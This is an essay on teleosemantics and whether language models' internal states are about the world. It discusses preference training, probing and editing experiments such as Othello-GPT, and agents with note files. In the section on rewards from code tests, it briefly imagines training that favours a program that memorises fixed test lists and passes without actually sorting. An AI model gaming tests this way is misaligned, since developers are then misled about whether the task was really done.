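A frog snaps its tongue at any small, dark object that moves across its field of view, whether the object is a fly or a pellet flicked by an experimenter. Teleosemantics can count snapping at the pellet as a mistake because it bases the meaning of the frog's visual state on evolutionary history. The state persisted because it often helped the frog's ancestors catch food, and pellets played no part in that. If the state instead meant whatever caused it, it would mean pellets too, and snapping at one would not be a mistake.

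It is harder to say exactly what the state represents. In the frog's pond, flies, food and small, dark, moving things nearly always go together. Fodor argued that selection for catching one is then also selection for catching the others, so "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" describe the state's function equally well. Responding to a pellet is an error if the state represents flies, but not if it represents small, dark, moving things. The usual reply is that only properties that helped cause the selection count, as with the heart's pumping and thumping. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out, this doesn't decide between the descriptions of the frog's state. Frogs got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both the look of the prey and its food value helped the state persist.

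Millikan focuses on the system that uses the state, such as the one that catches the frog's prey. She takes the state to represent what had to be present when that system succeeded in feeding the frog, which is frog food. Food needn't have been present every time the system acted, only often enough. Critics object that the frog also needed the fly to be uninfected and no crow to be nearby, so the content might have to be "uninfected food with no crow about".

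For Neander, what a state represents depends on what the system that produces it was selected to respond to. Selection can only favour abilities that some ancestors had, and no frog's visual system could detect food value. It could respond to small, dark, moving things, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. The frog therefore represents the pellet correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that strikes at the experimenter's hand misrepresents the hand.

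Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to challenge Millikan's theory. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things produce. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The state helps the kimu only by keeping them away from snorf. Millikan accepts that it means something like "fewer snorf this way", whereas on Neander's theory it means "red". Pietroski argues for "red" on the grounds that the kimu would approach a red flag even if somebody planted it among the snorf.

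Dretske, who came to combine information with function, discussed the distance problem using marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. Tiny internal magnets direct them down towards oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths, and it isn't clear whether their magnets then misrepresent where the oxygen is or correctly represent the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because then no fixed list of signals could be what it represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is fixed after all. For a language model, the list is usually fixed earlier, when its developers stop training it.

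In the AI safety researcher Abram Demski's short version of the theory, a symbol means whatever optimisation has shaped it to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse, since mapmakers change the map to fit the land. Mutual information can't explain this because it is the same in both directions. The theory also allows someone to be wrong about nearly everything nearby. A blindfolded man in Paris who thinks he is in London may picture the streets around him in detail. His picture fits London better, but it is a bad picture of Paris, because he formed it to keep track of where he is. One worry is that optimisation seems to need a mind, whose thoughts would need explaining in turn. Evolution avoids this problem, since it shapes eyes without having a mind. Human feedback is a harder case because it comes from people, whose thoughts are already about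 things.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply teleosemantics to language models. They use the idea, which Shea also defends, that learning can give a state its function, as evolution can. On their account, an internal state is about something in the world only if it carries information about that thing, selection or learning has given it the function of carrying that information, and the system uses the state because of the information it carries.

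They regard the information condition as easier to meet. People who have dealt with the world write the training text, and its form reflects some of the world's order. For example, "veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order they happened, and sentences tend to put words for related things close together. A system trained on this text is connected to the world through other people, as most people are to uranium.

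Selection is harder because a language model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the text, whatever the world is like. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function and ask whether training also gives the model ultimate functions that involve the world, such as describing things accurately. They argue for this more confidently from post-training than from pre-training.

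### Training a model to prefer accurate answers

Their example uses direct preference optimisation, a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, and judges mark the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods in it. Training then adjusts the model to increase

P = σ( β [ log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l)) ] ),

where w is the answer the judges preferred, l is the one they rejected, π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training began. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point.

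Suppose the question is where the Louvre is, and the model initially gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "Lyon" 0.4. P is 0.5 at this point because neither probability has changed. If training moves them to 0.8 and 0.1, the probability of "Paris" has been multiplied by 1.6 and that of "Lyon" by 0.25. The ratio of these factors is 6.4, so with β set to 1, P is 6.4/7.4, or about 0.86. The parameters that changed affect which city the model associates with the museum.

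Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this process keeps internal states because they help the model give true answers. Those states then have the function of tracking where things are, so a state that places the Louvre in Lyon misrepresents the Louvre. A model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states about the world, just as a frog that sometimes swallows pellets can have states about food. They think training for helpfulness and harmlessness can have a similar effect, because whether advice helps or hurts someone depends on more than its wording.

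*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), by Jumbly Grindrod, objects that it would be odd for "a relatively marginal procedure" to make the difference between having content and lacking it, since a pre-trained model is already impressive before preference training. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. A frog's eye does very little and yet has states with content, so a small change in training could add content without adding much ability. That answers the objection as stated, but critics have a better one. The formula for P has no term for the Louvre, which affects training only through the judges' choice of which answer to call w.

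In a related argument from 2021, Patrick Butlin held that a machine can understand a human language only if it has concepts that refer to the same things as some of that language's common words. A model that only predicts text performs purely linguistic tasks, whereas a chatbot may have tasks that concern the world. As Søgaard describes the view, training a chatbot on human feedback also makes it part of a process in which speakers share concepts through language, as Burge's patient shared the concept of arthritis with his doctor. Butlin's argument therefore relies on the community as well as on function. It would fail if a rater's click were too limited an exchange to count as sharing a concept, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument relies only on the click's effect on training.

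### Predicting text by tracking what caused it

The argument from pre-training starts from the fact that there are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. Suppose a collection of text compares the latitudes of 1,000 cities, two at a time. There are 499,500 pairs, so a model that memorised which city in each pair is further north would need 499,500 bits. A model that stored the cities in order from north to south would need only about 8,530 bits, less than 2 per cent as many. It could also compare pairs that nobody had written about, and it could use the same stored order for both "Oslo is north of Rome" and "Rome is south of Oslo".

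Pre-training rewards this kind of economy. A token that a model predicts with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store if the model is used to compress the text, so the whole text takes

Σ −log₂ p(token | earlier tokens)

bits. Training lowers this same sum. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when text comes from an orderly part of the world, the cheapest way to predict it is often to represent the hidden causes behind it. Training then keeps states that track those causes, which gives the states a function that involves the world. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, whose training data were lists of moves and whose activations nevertheless encode the state of the board.

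They limit this conclusion to certain domains, because most text is messier than a record of a board game. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that a match between a model's structure and the world's isn't enough by itself for the model to represent the world, but that text-based models may still do so if the match plays the right role in them.

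The argument from economy supports the claim that a model stores an order, but it is less certain what that order represents. Suppose every book had correctly placed Rome south of Oslo but wrongly placed it south of Cairo as well. The simplest way to predict those books would also put Rome south of Cairo, and pre-training would keep the internal state that put it there. So pre-training favours the latitude that the books give a city, which matches the real latitude only when the writers got it right.

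Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that functions depend on what actually happened, and that the writers did get the cities' locations right, mostly because of where the cities are. The frog's state would also have had a different function if its ancestors had eaten something other than insects. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't rule out that the function of the model's state is to track the text instead of the cities. A frog benefits from what it swallows, so its state would have been useless without food. A pre-trained model's state only has to help predict the next token, and it would have been just as useful if the cities had never existed and the books had been consistent fiction.

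They also suggest that a prompt can give a model's states a temporary function without changing any parameters. If a prompt contains worked examples of a task about the world, the model may in effect set itself the goal of getting that task right. They cite Patel and Pavlick's colour experiment, since whether a colour code matches "cyan" depends on the world. But GPT-3 scored almost as well when the examples came from a rotated colour wheel. If the prompt gave its states a function, that function seems to have been to continue the pattern in the examples, whether or not it was true of colours.

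### When all the raters are wrong

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue against the claim that language models represent the world. It argues that current models have trouble meeting the theory's requirements on the history of selection. On its account, the states of a pre-trained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It adds that a system may be competent about the world without representing it, at least where understanding is concerned.

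The disagreement shows up when raters share a false belief. Rome is about one degree further north than New York, but many people would guess the opposite because Rome is warmer. Suppose all the raters make this mistake and nobody looks at a map. They mark "New York is further north" as the accurate answer, and training strengthens an internal state that leads the model to give that answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière would presumably say that the state represents the two cities' latitudes inaccurately. If it represents human beliefs, as the conference paper holds, it is accurate, since people do believe that New York is further north. The two accounts also disagree about a model that resists the training and keeps answering "Rome", whose state would be accurate if it represents latitudes and inaccurate if it represents what people believe.

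The ratings fit the belief account better, because training penalizes the true answer and rewards the false one. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points to the same weakness, arguing that a text-only model has access to truths about the world only through the people who produce its text and feedback, and that they can easily distort those truths.

How far this counts against Coelho Mollo and Millière depends on which state training selected. The model may use one general state for latitude across thousands of cities. If the raters were right about most of those cities, the state persisted largely because it produced true answers, and the answer about New York is an error from a state that usually works. But training might instead have produced a state that affects only this one comparison. That state would never have helped the model say anything true about latitude,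 so it is hard to see how selection could have given it the function of tracking latitude.

The belief account also has a difficulty. A rater's belief affects training only through the button the rater presses. If a tired rater presses the wrong button, the model is trained on that press, whatever the rater believed. The reasoning that moves the content from latitudes to beliefs would therefore also move it from beliefs to button presses, and nobody thinks that a model's state for Rome is about buttons. A defender of the belief account needs a reason to exclude button presses, and that reason may also exclude beliefs, which would allow the state to be about the city itself.

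Neander's answer to the distance problem suggests such a reason. The frog's visual system responds to light in order to respond to prey, and not the other way round, so its state represents the prey. Developers similarly collect button presses to find out what raters believe, and ask what raters believe to find out which answers are true. If they discovered the mistake about Rome, they would throw out the ratings. The selection process is therefore aimed at latitudes if it includes the developers, but the training algorithm alone isn't, because it raises P for whichever answer carries the label w.

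So the dispute is partly about whether the developers belong to the process that gives the states their functions. Including them is a problem for teleosemantics, which was meant to explain how content could arise from things that have none, because the developers' aims already have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this because they claim only that a model's states have intrinsic meaning, which may have come from other things with meaning, as the meaning of a person's thoughts about uranium does. Someone who wants a model's content to be independent of human purposes can't give this answer.

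### Rewards from running code and checking proofs

In some post-training, the reward comes from an automatic test rather than anyone's judgment. For example, the model writes a program, a computer runs it on a set of tests, and the reward depends on the results. Or the model writes a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. The proof earns the reward if the checker accepts it, even if every mathematician expected it to fail.

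This makes the belief account much less plausible for some states. Suppose a model learns to write programs that sort lists, and each test checks whether the numbers come out in order. Training keeps a state because it leads to programs that sort correctly, whatever a rater might think of them. Running a program is also a physical process in a computer, so what the program does is more than a fact about text.

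People's beliefs can still affect the reward through the tests. The year 1900 wasn't a leap year, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A programmer who thinks every fourth year is a leap year may write a test that requires the answer "yes" for 1900. Running the code shows what it returns, but the test compares this with the programmer's belief about the calendar. This case has the same form as the one about Rome. Similarly, a proof checker can't verify that somebody translated a theorem correctly into the formal language. If the translation is wrong, the model is rewarded for proving a different statement.

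The frog's problem of rival contents also arises here. If the tests always use the same three lists, a program that recognises them and prints stored answers will pass. Training would keep a state that led to such programs, and "passes these tests" would describe its function at least as well as "sorts lists". Tests on new lists separate the two, because only a program that sorts will keep passing. A developer can therefore reduce the ambiguity by changing the tests, whereas a philosopher cannot change the frogs' past environment, in which prey and small, dark, moving things coincided.

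Rewards of this kind strengthen Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument for states about programs and proofs. They do little to support it for states about Paris or uranium, because no test of a sorting program depends on either. The argument would extend to states about the 7.05 train only if the reward depended on whether the passenger got a seat, not just on whether a simulated booking page displayed a confirmation.

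### A map of Earth on Mars

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to applying teleosemantics to language models at all. He argues that the theory got its plausibility from creatures such as frogs. A frog encounters the world directly, its own needs determine what counts as success, and it succeeds by coping with that world. A language model encounters text, is judged by its raters' standards, and succeeds by producing suitable language. Cojocariu grants that training is a real form of selection but denies that it selects for contact with the world, because the model receives only a number from a rater, which makes some kinds of text more likely.

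Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Their language soon changes, because "heavy" and "light" apply differently in weaker gravity and "outside" now means a place where they would die. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air, and will change only when it trains on text the settlers have written. He concludes that the model's states vary with text about a world and not with the world itself, and that having the world as a distant cause isn't the same as being connected to it.

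The Mars story shows convincingly that a text-only model can't track changes in its surroundings, but it is weaker evidence that the model's states aren't about anything. Teleosemantics doesn't require a state to currently vary with what it represents. If a frog spends the rest of its life in a laboratory where only pellets fly past, its states still have the function they acquired in the pond, which is how the theory explains the frog's errors. The advice about fresh air also seems to be dangerously bad advice about going outside, which it could hardly be if "outside" referred to nothing.

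Cojocariu's argument about who sets the standard is stronger. A frog goes hungry when its internal state fails, but a model loses nothing it needed when a person disapproves of its answer. Yet it isn't clear why the need has to belong to the system that has the state. A guide dog learns to stop at kerbs for its owner's safety, and its trainer decides what counts as a mistake, but its perception of a kerb is presumably about the kerb. Cojocariu can reply that the dog could already see kerbs before anyone trained it. He holds that reference builds on this earlier contact, which an organism has through a series of encounters that matter to it, and that a system that starts with words can't work backwards to it.

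With this reply, the argument no longer rests on selection, since grounding now requires encounters of a kind that no training on text could supply. The reply would apply even if every rater were perfectly accurate. It also makes his objection to raters less important than it first appears. A proof checker has no beliefs that a model could acquire from it, yet Cojocariu would presumably still deny that a model trained with one had grounded states.

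### Swampman and identical copies

If content depends on history, a thing without the right history has no content, however it behaves. Donald Davidson (1987) imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, the particles there form an exact replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks like Davidson, and no friend notices the difference. On Davidson's own theory, and on teleosemantics, Swampman has no thoughts about anything, at least at first, which many people find incredible.

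Defenders reply that we aren't used to judging such cases. In nature, anything as intricately organised as an eye has a history of selection, so we assume one automatically. Dretske imagined that a storm in a junkyard produces a replica of his old car, with a dial where the fuel gauge was. The dial doesn't move as the tank empties. Nobody designed it to show anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, though we are tempted to call it broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another reply, that Swampman could appear to have thoughts without having any, just as Putnam's XYZ appears to be water but isn't. Even those who credit Swampman with thoughts have to admit that he can't remember Davidson's childhood and isn't married to Davidson's wife.

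Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a language-model version of Swampman, in which someone fills an untrained model with random numbers that happen to match those of a fully trained one exactly. They hold that the model's states represent nothing, because no training has made any of its outputs successes or failures. If someone then trained it, even briefly, it would start to acquire functions. The verdict that the untrained model represents nothing is easier to accept than the verdict on Swampman, because we readily imagine what it is like to be Swampman and few people imagine anything similar for a file of numbers.

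Søgaard imagines two identical models, only one of which has been fine-tuned. This case needs less of a coincidence, because the pre-trained model might already be so good that fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. Engineers constantly copy models, back them up and develop them in different directions, so he thinks basing reference on fine-tuning soon leads to absurd differences between copies.

With direct preference optimisation, it would still be a remarkable accident for training to leave the model unchanged. P is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, so each pair pushes the parameters in some direction, and the model would stay the same only if all the pushes cancelled. This outcome is less remarkable when rewards come from tests, because some reinforcement learning methods adjust a model only when one attempt at a problem does better than another. Those methods would not change a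 model that solves every problem on every attempt.

But it isn't obvious that the two models in Søgaard's case would differ in reference. Selection requires variation, and fine-tuning that changes nothing hasn't selected one state over another. Biologists face a similar question when a useful trait has spread to a whole population. The trait can keep its function if selection still removes harmful mutations, and Peter Schwartz proposed that it also keeps its function through periods without variation, as long as it remains useful. Both ideas explain how a state keeps a function it already has. Fine-tuning that has no effect hasn't supplied a function, so either both models got it from pre-training or neither has it.

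Ordinary copying is also compatible with the view. A backup has its parameters because the original had them, and the original had them because of training. The backup therefore inherits the training history along with the parameters, much as a tadpole inherits genes that selection favoured in its ancestors.

A real difference appears only if two models have different histories but happen to end up with the same parameters. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe such a pair, in which one model goes through pre-training and post-training and the other reaches exactly the same parameters through pre-training alone. They accept that states that owe their content to post-training would represent the world only in the first model, while states that got their content from pre-training would represent it in both. An externalist will find this no stranger than Putnam's case of the two Oscars.

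Fodor would have objected that if identical models can differ in content, then content is useless to science, because the models will do the same things whatever their histories. Defenders of teleosemantics reply that biology still counts a kidney that no longer works as a kidney. History also matters in practice for correcting a model. An engineer can use the parameters alone to predict that the model will wrongly place New York north of Rome, but she has to look at the ratings used in training to find out why it learned that answer.

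## Tests of what an internal state is about

An engineer who wants to predict from a model's parameters that it will wrongly place New York north of Rome first has to find an internal state related to latitude. Suppose she finds one whose value is higher for cities further north. The model might never use it, or it might track something that usually goes with latitude, such as cold winters. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers three requirements for judging such cases, based on views that philosophers of cognitive science widely share. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding pairs each requirement with an experiment and calls the requirements building blocks for a theory of representation,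 not a complete theory.

### Three requirements and three experiments

A probe tests for information. In its simplest, linear form it is

g(h) = softmax(W h),

where h is the vector of activations and W is a table of numbers with one row for each possible label. Each row produces a score, and the softmax function turns the scores s into probabilities, e^(s_k) / Σ e^(s_j). Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Researchers fit W on some examples and test it on others. If the probe's average loss on the new examples is L bits, the activations carry at least H(Z) − L bits about the property Z. For a property with 1.5 bits of uncertainty, a loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 1.3.

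A flexible probe can succeed even if the model never worked out the property, because activations preserve nearly everything in the input and a powerful enough probe could work it out by itself. Researchers therefore run the same probe on a network with random parameters, or train it on scrambled labels that it could learn only by memorising them. If the probe does equally well in these tests, its success on the trained model is not evidence that the model worked out the property.

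To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers change its activations and watch the output. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If an edit removes only the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move towards 50 per cent. If the model instead prefers "was" to "were" by 99 to 1, the edit has damaged something else, probably the tense. One vector carries many properties, so Harding also requires that probes for other properties give roughly the same readings before and after the edit.

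To test for misrepresentation, we edit the state towards the truth and check whether the model's error disappears. Harding imagines that the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. We could push the relevant state towards "noun" and leave the rest alone. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, the original state misrepresented the word. The case is hypothetical, but tracing a real error this way would be much better evidence of content than a successful probe, since it would show that the model failed because the state was false.

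*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this third requirement, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success. A forager who believes that every red mushroom is deadly will stay healthy, and correcting her belief might put her health at risk. This is a good objection to Harding's experiment, which counts a state as wrong only if correcting it improves performance, but not to the requirement itself, since the forager's belief is false and so can misrepresent. The paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about it less general. Harding does this deliberately, to separate the question of what a state represents from the grounding problem.

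### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the best-known application of these methods, Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a model called Othello-GPT on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

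The network was trained to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "C5", with one token for each of the 60 squares outside the centre. Nothing in the input stated that there was a board, or that C5 is next to C4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's most probable move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. For a version trained on about 110,000 championship games, the rate was 5.17 per cent.

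Memorisation can't explain this success. Every game opens with one of four moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy still chose illegal moves only 0.02 per cent of the time in games that were not in its training data.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, not much better than the 27 per cent error on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time, against about 26 per cent on the untrained network. Because the moves determine the board, a flexible probe might have learned the rules of Othello by itself, but then it should have done well on both networks.

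To test whether the network used the representation, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then checked whether the predicted moves became the legal moves on the altered board. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal ones plus the legal ones it had missed. They had to repeat the edit in several layers because later layers partly restored the original board from information the edit had not changed.

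Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict the wrong labels. Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right 99.6 per cent of the time in its best layer, compared with 61.8 per cent for always guessing the most common colour for that square and turn.

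A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it cannot work out a disc's colour from whether the disc is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. That requires multiplication. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Then m = c × t is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and recovering the colour means multiplying m by t.

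With the right labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors when the predictions are compared with the altered board.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One square changed, board reachable in play (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One square changed, board unreachable (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
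| Disc's colour changed (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Disc erased (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edits after move 30 (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Othello-GPT therefore meets the requirements of information and use about as clearly as any network has. The evidence on misrepresentation is weaker. An edited state misrepresents the actual game and leads the network to choose illegal moves, so the state can be wrong, but the researchers caused those errors. A more convincing experiment would start with one of the championship model's own illegal moves, find a square that the model's internal state represents incorrectly, correct only that square, and check whether the model still makes the illegal move.

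### Local rules and impossible streets

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network doesn't use only its representation of the board to find legal moves. If it computed the board first and the legal moves from it, the board should be complete in an earlier layer than the moves. But from about move 30 onwards, the correct moves often appeared before the board was complete. Near the end of a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough to find them. Because the board still affected the network's moves, as the last row of the table shows, Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network has several mechanisms for finding legal moves.

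*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a post from 2024, argues that the model computes even the board from many separate rules, each concerned with a small part of it. One such rule might be that if someone has just played A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, a particular disc changes colour. The result could still be about the board, even though this is a surprising way to compute it, because how a system arrives at a state and what the state is about are different questions. Cells in the visual cortex also respond to small parts of a scene.

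Incoherence is a more serious problem. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi rides. The networks nearly always produced legal turns, and probes could recover the current intersection. Two routes that end at the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, should allow exactly the same continuations, and routes that end at different intersections should not, but the networks often failed tests of this. The researchers also reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's routes, and it contained nonexistent streets, some of which would have had to pass over other streets. Networks trained on efficient routes easily got lost when forced to take a detour.

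On the same kind of test, the Othello network trained on random games did well and the one trained on championship games did badly. Random games include many unusual positions, so a network can't predict them well by learning only what usually happens. Whether a network forms a coherent internal model seems to depend on its training data as well as its task.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues examined how trained networks generalise when they learn a new task from a little data. A network trained to predict the orbits of planets didn't apply Newton's law when it was trained further to predict forces. The formulas that best described its answers were wrong and differed between samples of solar systems. Othello networks that had to reconstruct the board sometimes got discs wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The internal state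 of such a network might represent the legal next moves more faithfully than the discs.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, are more optimistic. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA and Mistral, and report up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding and very similar board features across the models. This similarity makes it unlikely that Li and colleagues' result was a peculiarity of one network. It doesn't answer Vafa and colleagues, because models could share the features needed to predict next moves and still generalise badly to other tasks.

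### A board or a list of moves

Even if a network passes every one of these tests, its state might still be about the list of moves and not about a board, since the moves completely determine the board. A probe that detects "E6 is mine" also detects that the list is one of the many that leave E6 held by the current player.

The best evidence against reading the state as being about past moves comes from edits that change it to match a board no legal game can reach. After such an edit, there is no legal list of moves for the state to be about, yet the network still predicts the moves that the impossible board would allow. This is easy to explain if the state describes a board. A defender of the other reading could say that each square's part of the state records a separate fact about past moves, and that the edit combines these facts in a way no real game could. That is possible, but it is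 hard to see what, apart from the board, would make those particular facts belong together.

Even so, "board" here can mean only a position in the abstract game. A computer program generated the random games, so nobody placed any discs. The championship games came from players who looked at discs, but the edits can't reveal that connection, for the same reason that no probe could distinguish the models trained on Earth and Twin Earth.

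The relabelling argument also has an exact counterpart in Othello. Swapping the letter and number in every square's name, so that A4 becomes D1 and C5 becomes E3, reflects the board across a diagonal, leaves the opening position unchanged and turns every legal game into another legal game. A network trained on random games fits both readings equally well, and no experiment on its activations could show whether its "A4" state is about A4 or D1. If anything settles the matter, it is the convention by which people named the squares.

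### What a label can hide

Researchers usually name an internal state after whatever seems to activate it. They may call a direction in a model's activations a "dog feature" because it is high for sentences about dogs. Such names can mislead, as happened with Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues probed for black and white, the obvious categories to anyone looking at the board, and when linear probes failed, they concluded that the network's code was essentially nonlinear. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions".

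They also give an example from physics, in which a model of the physical world contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron could be a complicated representation of distance or a simple representation of distance squared, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Both descriptions fit the neuron exactly, so measuring it more accurately won't show which is right. Looking at how the rest of the model uses the activation might, if later steps use it only to compute gravity.

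If the dog feature is really about pets that need walking, it should activate strongly for a ferret on a lead and weakly for a wild dog. Researchers can check both predictions, and can also increase the feature's activation to see whether the model starts writing about barking or about leads. Each test rules out some rival labels, but there will always be others that nobody thought to try. Harding accepts that the three requirements do little to determine exactly what a state represents. If two properties always occur together in the training data and no edit can change one without the other, there may be no fact about which of them the state represents. The label "dog" may then be a useful approximation.

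### Referential profiles

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* proposes that inherited reference guides a model's behaviour through a referential profile, a set of abilities to use an expression, tell its referent apart from others, draw inferences and accept corrections. A profile for "Paris" includes treating Paris as the capital of France, as the city that contains the Louvre and as a different place from Paris, Texas. Different contexts bring out different parts of the profile. The paper describes such profiles as numerically structured, meaning that they consist of weights and activations. It relies on philosophical argument and some algebra, and reports no new experiments.

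The algebra traces how a relation in text could become part of a network's workings. In one step of a network, each output is a weighted sum of inputs, y_i = Σ W_ij x_j, so the weight W_ij is exactly how much y_i changes when x_j increases by one. At the final layer, the adjustment that training makes to the score z_v of each possible next token v depends on

∂L/∂z_v = p(v) − 1 if v is the correct token, and p(v) otherwise,

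where L is the loss and p(v) is the probability the model gave to v. For instance, if the text reads "Paris is the capital of France" and the model gave "France" 0.6 and "Texas" 0.1, training pushes up the score for "France" with a force of 0.4 and pushes down the score for "Texas" with a force of 0.1. Every example therefore sets the right continuation against all the others. The paper concludes that a relation such as the one between Paris and France ends up spread over many weights, which also serve other relations.

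*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* cites other researchers' interventions as evidence. In 2024, Anthropic reported a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. The name reaches the model as several tokens, so the feature seems to treat the whole phrase as the name of one thing. Dai and colleagues found neurons in BERT that contribute to particular facts, and altering them changed BERT's ability to state those facts. The same fact can be worded in different ways, so it is less likely that the neurons are only sensitive to one fixed phrase. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) extended the method to emotion concepts. They found internal directions that generalise across contexts and change a model's behaviour when strengthened. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* takes this as a sign that tone and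 attitude are also part of a profile, but denies that it shows the model feels anything.

The proposal is incomplete as an account of reference. The imagined model whose training text a machine typed at random would have the same profiles and steerable features. The paper accepts that mathematics doesn't create reference, and attributes reference to human practice. Profiles therefore explain how a model keeps track of what its words refer to, if they refer to anything, but the history of the words has to explain why they refer.

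### Contents that match no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt an assumption behind everything so far, that the right label exists and only has to be found. A model's training differs so much from a human life that its states may track features of the world that help with prediction or reward but that people have never had a reason to name. One possible example is the agents that learned to communicate about photographs and could then communicate about random noise. Another is a state that groups Othello boards by their legal next moves, which is easy to describe but isn't how players think about the board.

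It is hard to test whether a state represents a property we have no concept of, because a probe needs labelled examples and nobody could label them. Researchers can instead collect the inputs that produce similar activations and the edits that produce similar outputs, and look for what they have in common. Harding mentions automated searches of this kind. If a search finds a property that takes a page to describe, we might still confirm that the state carries information about it, that the model uses that information, and that correcting the state repairs errors.

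Two accounts that usually agree about ordinary words would also disagree if a model's internal states had alien contents. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model's outputs get their meaning from its internal states, so users could misinterpret an output by taking it to mean something the model did not represent. Suppose the state behind a model's use of "Paris" represents an odd category that covers Paris and a few other cities, which the model tells apart only when it has to. On their account, readers who take the word to name the French capital might be slightly wrong. On the other account, the word's reference comes from its history in human speech, so the readers are right, and the oddness of the state affects only how well the model uses the word. The second account seems better for names, because Luke's confused idea of Peano didn't change whom he was writing about, but it doesn't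 help determine what the state itself represents.

### Which part of an agent has the content

Many current systems combine a language model with stored notes, search and other tools. Coelho Mollo and Millière list several things that could bear content in such a system, including the model, a planning component, the temporary state of the whole system and the loop of tool use over time. They suggest that different components may acquire content in different ways.

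Consider an agent that orders flour for a bakery. It consists of a language model, a file of notes and a tool that sends orders to a mill. One note reads "mill closed on Fridays", but the mill closes on Thursdays, so when the agent places an order on a Thursday, nothing arrives. Harding's experiments can be applied to the file as well as to activations. Changing the day in the note changes when the agent orders, which shows that the agent uses the note, and correcting the day prevents the failure. The model's activations also represent the wrong day while it reads the note, but correcting them fixes only one order, whereas correcting the note fixes all the later ones, which is a reason to locate the lasting error in the file.

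The note could mean something even if it were not in English. If the agent had written "m-5", a code no person uses, the file would have no meaning in any human language, but it would still mislead the agent about the mill because of how the model writes and reads such codes. The content would belong to the file and the model together, so if the baker replaced the model with one that read "m-5" differently, the same file could be about something else. Andy Clark and David Chalmers made a related argument about people in 1998. They described a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook for the address of a museum, and argued that the notebook holds part of what he believes.

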